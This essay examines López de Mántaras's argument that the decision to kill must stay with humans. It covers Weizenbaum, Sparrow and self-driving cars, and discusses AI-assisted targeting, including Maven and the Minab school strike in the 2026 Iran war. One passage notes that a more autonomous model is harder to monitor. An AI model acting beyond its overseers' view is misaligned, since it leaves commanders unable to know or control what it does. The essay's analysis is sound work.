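In his 2024 slides, López de Mántaras reported that GPT-4, then a leading language model, could tell legal chess openings from illegal ones 90% of the time. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. He concluded that such models paraphrase what they have read and do not reason. That was a fair point about GPT-4, but by late 2026 AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics, which recitation explains poorly. SMC Spain mentions OpenAI's solution to one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, though some mathematicians accused the company of plagiarism.

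López de Mántaras still holds the main premise. In *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"* (September 2026), he said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works "exclusively on linguistic form", without any real connection to meaning. In a lecture abstract, López de Mántaras (2026) says that AI still lacks basic knowledge of the world, and that a machine needs to interact with the world through a body to understand it.

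In his remarks on Astra, he concedes more than he seems to intend. He calls it a "neurosymbolic" system because some of its most spectacular results depend on extra tools, memory and techniques from outside language models. In 2022 he had expected more general AI to come from combining learning and reasoning in this way. Such systems now succeed at many tasks that he thought required understanding. One can still deny that they understand anything in his sense, but it is harder to infer from this that they must fail at any particular task.

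This progress helps weapons less than it might appear to. A drone that must work while the enemy jams its radio cannot use a model in a distant data centre. It needs a model small enough to run on its own computer, and smoke may obscure its camera's view of people who are trying to hide. A large model's skill at mathematics is little evidence that the drone will recognise a surrender under those conditions.

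One of his worries has grown as the technology has advanced. He says of Astra that the more autonomously these systems can act, the harder it can be to determine what they are doing, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the new model is harder to monitor. A commander needs to know roughly what a weapon will do before releasing it, and this could be harder with a more capable but less transparent system.

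### Evidence from recent wars

Armies publish very little about how often their systems mistake civilians for combatants. The figures they do release tend to measure other things, such as how often weapons hit their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the hit rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person had usually picked the target, so this increase does not show whether a drone can distinguish civilians from combatants.

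Evidence from Gaza is more relevant, although it concerns software that recommends targets to people. Brunet argues that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without checking whether its proposals are reasonable, contributed to the enormous number of civilian deaths there. He names Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* in 2024 that the army had checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that about 90% were right. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists.

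If the officers' account is correct, only about a tenth of the people Lavender flagged were mistakes, a far smaller share than for the imaginary program in the town. But they also said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes. They said the army accepted that error rate and for a time allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. People set those limits, and an autonomous weapon with Arkin's governor, though free of fear and anger, would have applied the same ones if its commanders had entered them.

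## Why he says the decision to kill must stay with people

López de Mántaras would still object to an autonomous weapon that followed the laws of war perfectly. In his 2022 article, he writes that even if machines gained the necessary abilities in the very long term, delegating the decision to kill to one of them would, in his opinion, be *indigne*, Catalan for "unworthy" or "shameful". In his earlier English essay on BBVA OpenMind, he wrote "indecent", without adding "in my opinion".

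Better sensors or smarter models would not resolve this objection. Just before raising it, López de Mántaras says that even if engineers could write completely reliable software, the designers of autonomous systems would still face ethical dilemmas. He imagines a machine with the abilities needed to apply distinction, proportionality and precaution, but without a conscience, which he does not expect machines to have. López de Mántaras and Brunet write that AI systems have no intentionality and never will. In *Can there be an ethical AI?*, a 2023 video for the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB, López de Mántaras explains why nobody can program a machine to make moral decisions. His claim about weapons is therefore that skill at following the rules is not enough when the machine has no intentions of its own.

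López de Mántaras does not say whether delegating the decision to kill would be unworthy because it insults the victim, who dies without anyone having considered him, or because it disgraces the people who delegate it. He gives no argument that would settle this. He comes closest earlier in the same article, when he agrees with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum.

### Weizenbaum on wisdom

In *Towards Artificial Intelligence*, López de Mántaras (2018) endorsed the central rule of Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), that no machine should make fully autonomous decisions, or give advice, where this requires human values and the wisdom that comes from human experience. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, and was alarmed at how seriously people took it. His book is largely about which tasks people should keep for themselves.

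López de Mántaras has his own reason for accepting the rule. He expects machines' intelligence to remain alien to human needs and values, however sophisticated it becomes, because machines lack a human body and very probably won't grow up in a society as children do. He does not spell out what this means for weapons, but a straightforward implication is that a machine should not decide to kill someone if that decision requires a sense of what a life is worth to the person who loses it.

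Weizenbaum conceded that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in a court case, but objected that it would do so on a basis no human being should accept. The objection helps López de Mántaras because it applies even when he grants that the machine gets the answer right.

George Orwell's account of an incident in the Spanish Civil War shows what a lawful decision to kill can miss. He had an enemy soldier in his sights, but the man was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, because he could see that the man was a fellow creature. The laws of war allowed the shot, and a weapon that applied all three rules perfectly could have fired. Soldiers also kill out of hatred, and engineers could program a weapon to spare people who pose no immediate threat. But that would be a general policy chosen in advance, and nobody would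 have looked at this man and decided to spare him.

One problem with Weizenbaum's rule is that it covers advice as well as decisions, so it would rule out software that recommends targets. López de Mántaras doesn't go that far. He and Brunet accept military AI if an expert reviews its results, and he told the magazine *Barcelona Metròpolis* that he was not against programs that advise judges on parole, provided somebody checks them for bias first. He seems to hold a weaker version, in which a machine may advise but a person must decide. Another problem is that some decisions to kill take very little wisdom, such as a gunner's decision to fire at a tank advancing on his position.

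### Sparrow on respect between enemies

The philosopher Robert Sparrow offers a different defence, which López de Mántaras does not cite in the 2022 article. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* starts from a 1972 essay by Thomas Nagel on why some acts remain forbidden in war even when they would help to win it. Nagel argued that people owe one another respect even as enemies, so whatever someone intentionally does to another person "must be aimed at him as a subject". A soldier who asks whether the man in front of him is a combatant has accepted that the man might have a right not to be attacked, and in that sense treats him as a person. When an autonomous weapon picks its target, nobody asks whether the man it kills is a combatant.

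Sparrow raises a problem with this. The weapon is not a moral agent, so perhaps it is only a tool an officer uses to kill. An officer who launches a cruise missile at distant coordinates is unlikely to know who is there, and someone who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it. If they can still respect their victims, so can an officer who releases an autonomous weapon.

Sparrow's final argument therefore rests on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier is a war crime, even though it causes him no suffering, because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Societies partly decide what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental than any particular custom. Sparrow thinks sending a machine to kill expresses a similar contempt, because most people already see it that way. He cites a survey that found strong hostility to robots authorised to kill. He admits this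 makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but considers it strong enough to justify a treaty.

The weakness is serious because opinions change. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so would protect American troops. If respect depends on what people currently find shocking, an army could make its weapons acceptable by getting the public used to them. Sparrow's reading also has institutional support. According to Radiocable's *La ONU urge regular las armas autónomas* (2026), the United Nations and the Red Cross warned in August 2026 that the world was approaching a "moral red line" at which machines decide whom to kill. But both institutions were asking for new rules at the time, so the warning reflects the convention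 they want as much as the existing one.

López de Mántaras would also have trouble arguing from convention, because in the *Barcelona Metròpolis* interview he doubted that countries and cultures could share an ethics of AI, "except in very basic matters". He would have to count the decision to kill among those matters. That is plausible, but he does not say so in the interview.

### Is a bomb any more respectful?

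Landmines and artillery shells kill without any consideration of the victim. An opponent of autonomous weapons can reply that mines are wrong too, but few people who want to ban autonomous weapons also want to ban artillery, though both kill people whom nobody has looked at.

Shelling a building and releasing an autonomous weapon differ in degree. An officer who shells a building has judged that this particular building is a lawful target at that moment, while one who releases an autonomous weapon has judged that anything matching a description within some area is a lawful target. If the area is a road on which an enemy column is driving and the weapon strikes within a minute, the two judgements are almost the same. If the weapon searches a province for a week, the officer has decided very little about the people it kills. The moral objection therefore seems strong against the weapon that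 searches for a week and weak against the one that strikes within a minute, but in his sentence López de Mántaras condemns both equally.

A harder objection concerns the number of deaths. If soldiers would kill 300 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 200, anyone who still insists on soldiers has to explain why who decides matters more than whether those 100 people live. Arkin's hope that robots will behave better than soldiers makes this objection serious, even if nobody can yet show that he is right.

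Sparrow answers that the standard for sparing civilians is perfection, not the performance of the average soldier. Nobody could excuse killing two civilians for every ten combatants, deliberately or negligently, by pointing out that other troops usually kill three. He is right about deliberate and negligent killing, but some civilian deaths are honest mistakes, and it seems perverse to prefer the method that causes more of them. He also considers whether civilians might choose the machines. The historian Brian Williams reported that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Sparrow regards such consent as coerced, since the civilians are choosing between two threats they did nothing to cause. Their choice may not authorise either attack, but it is still good evidence of which one they would rather face.

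López de Mántaras's view is probably most defensible if it treats delegating the decision to kill as a grave wrong that saving enough lives could outweigh. The word *indigne* sounds more absolute than that. It would also be odd for civilians to bear the harm of an absolute ban when the respect in Sparrow's argument is owed partly to enemy soldiers.

### Why he accepts the self-driving car

López de Mántaras does accept saving lives as a reason to replace people with machines in the case of self-driving cars. In the interview, published on barcelona.cat while scientists were still working on a Covid-19 vaccine, he said that people and machines together usually make better decisions than machines alone. He made an exception for the level 5 car, which drives itself everywhere without human help. He said it makes "perfect sense" to replace the driver completely in this case, because such cars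 will save thousands of lives once they are common.

He knows that self-driving cars may have to make lethal choices. In the 2022 article, just before turning to weapons, he writes that a car could decide to run over a pedestrian to avoid a collision that might hurt its passengers. Pujol Gebellí (2021), in *Machines do not know how to decide*, also quotes him wondering whether a car that has learned the traffic rules would react properly to something unforeseen, such as a large puddle that would make a human driver brake by intuition. He questions whether the cars are ready, but he does not call it unworthy to let them drive.

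Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, accuses philosophers in general of applying a double standard to autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Either machine may misjudge a confusing scene, be hacked, or kill without anyone clearly being to blame. Dombrovszki concludes that people should welcome both technologies or reject both, unless someone finds a morally relevant difference.

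López de Mántaras cannot use expected benefit to distinguish the car from the weapon. If saving lives justifies the car, it would also justify a weapon that saved lives, and his objection is meant to hold even for a weapon that obeys every rule. He could argue that autonomous weapons will never save lives overall, because they cause arms races and make wars easier to start. That may be true, but it is a separate argument that depends on how states behave.

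Consent is a slightly better argument, but it only distinguishes cars from weapons in general, not autonomous weapons from other weapons. Passengers choose to get into the car. Pedestrians don't make that choice, but they benefit from safer roads and can vote for the politicians who regulate the cars. An enemy soldier gets no benefit from an autonomous weapon that targets him and has no say in its rules, but he doesn't consent to being bombed by a conventional weapon either.

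Intention is the most promising way to distinguish autonomous weapons from self-driving cars. A weapon fails if the soldier it targets jumps clear, whereas a car's makers want the pedestrian to escape. According to Dombrovszki, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser drew a similar distinction in 2015. They compared an autonomous weapon to a sociopath who joins the army and kills efficiently, but is indifferent to his victims' suffering. Many people would find it wrong to send him into battle, even though he obeys every law of war. They argued that the comparison doesn't apply to self-driving cars, because cars have a peaceful purpose and only rarely make lethal choices.

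Dombrovszki replies that killing enemy combatants is lawful, so a comparison of how often the two machines kill should count only accidental civilian deaths. That assumes what is in dispute, since the respect Nagel describes is owed to combatants too. The better reply is that in an army the commander supplies the intention and soldiers, human or not, carry it out. Shells have no intentions either, and people do not usually object to them for that reason.

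López de Mántaras can therefore accept self-driving cars and reject autonomous weapons without contradicting himself, if he holds that deliberate killing requires a human judgement about the person killed and that driving does not. But intention then explains only why cars are exempt from that requirement. To explain why the judgement must be human, he still needs Weizenbaum's argument about wisdom or Nagel's argument about respect. He has stated only part of the first and has not used the second.

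### Doctor Frankenstein and the commander

As machines gain autonomy, López de Mántaras wants society to demand more responsibility from the people who design them. His comparison with Dr Frankenstein fits this view. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein brings a creature to life, abandons it in horror and takes far too long to admit his part in the murders that follow. A designer who builds a weapon and then blames the algorithm would be doing much the same.

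He applies the same principle to lesser harms. He told Pujol Gebellí that when a program reproduces racial prejudice, the programmer is at fault, not the machine. That article also mentions lethal weapons, but the mention is the journalist's own. In the *Barcelona Metròpolis* interview he held users responsible along with designers and programmers, and he and Brunet write that both makers and users must answer for what AI does. For a weapon, the most important user is the commander who deploys it. He and Brunet also write that no built-in rules or technical limits can stop unscrupulous people from misusing AI.

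Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody may deserve the blame when an autonomous weapon commits a crime. Dombrovszki retells the argument with a weapon that mistakenly destroys a village of civilians. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. The programmers may not have known what a learning system would do, and hardly anyone on their team understood the whole system. Some may have written their code for a self-driving car and never learned that an army had bought it. The commander may have understood the software even less.

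The usual reply is that the commander knew enough to be blamed. Someone who releases a weapon near a village without knowing how it will behave is to blame because acting in such ignorance is reckless with other people's lives. This seems right for a poorly tested weapon, but less convincing for one that passed honest and demanding tests and then failed in a way nobody foresaw. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, most war crimes require intent and knowledge, so a commander who reasonably trusted the weapon has probably committed none. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concedes that his earlier argument is controversial and may need a richer kind of autonomy than many of these weapons will have. He says some of those in early development probably just carry out their commanders' intentions.

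López de Mántaras says that society should *demand* more responsibility, which suggests a way to narrow the remaining gap, since society can do this in advance without waiting to find out who was at fault. European product law already makes manufacturers pay for the harm that defective products cause, even if they were not careless. A similar rule could make an arms company or an army pay for every unlawful death its autonomous weapons cause. It would work less well for weapons than for cars, because a villager in a war zone can rarely sue a foreign army the way a pedestrian's family can sue a carmaker at home. Paying compensation is also not the same as accepting blame. *Ethics in crisis* (2024), an article in a human rights journal from the University of Deusto, argues that autonomous violence reduces the attackers' moral responsibility and devalues their victims, and compensation would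 not obviously prevent either.

### When a person only approves

The expert review that López de Mántaras and Brunet require for military AI would make whoever takes a decision responsible for it. But a reviewer can accept a system's advice without making a judgment of their own. In the *Barcelona Metròpolis* interview, López de Mántaras describes a judge in the United States who did this to save himself work, refusing parole to an African American prisoner on a program's advice. When the prisoner appealed and asked for the reasons, nobody could give them, and he won.

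In war, the reviewer has less time and the victim cannot appeal. *Los robots asesinos no deben tener cabida* (Zeballos Báez, 2026) reports that António Guterres warned in November 2026 that current wars have become testing grounds for choosing targets with AI. A prominent case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, though López de Mántaras does not use it. *Newsweek* reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

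Maven is not an autonomous weapon as long as people order the strikes. It reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

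A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to seriously examine a target. But if 50 officers were on duty at any moment, each target could have had 72 minutes of one officer's attention, and planners may have studied many of the targets before the war began. Outsiders can't say whether the reviewers had time to think unless they know how many there were and when they reviewed the targets.

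More time might not have saved the school. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If the main cause was an old record, Palantir could be right about its software and the approval could still have been meaningless. An officer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated file that produced it will approve it after an hour as readily as after a minute. Real control requires a second source of information, such as a recent photograph, and the authority to refuse. A record of how often reviewers refused would be better evidence of such control than an assurance that a human was involved.

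Some critics think no such improvements will be enough. Ramos-Zaga (2025), in *Insuficiencia estructural del control humano significativo en armas autónomas*, calls meaningful human control structurally insufficient for autonomous weapons. The Iran case does not prove this, but it shows a danger in asking one expert to answer for the final decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the operator takes the blame for a failure that began elsewhere in the system. An officer who had a few minutes and an outdated file would be convenient to punish for Minab. It would be fairer to start with whoever failed to update the file, ignored the warnings or set the pace. López de Mántaras's demand that designers and users answer for these systems leaves room for that.
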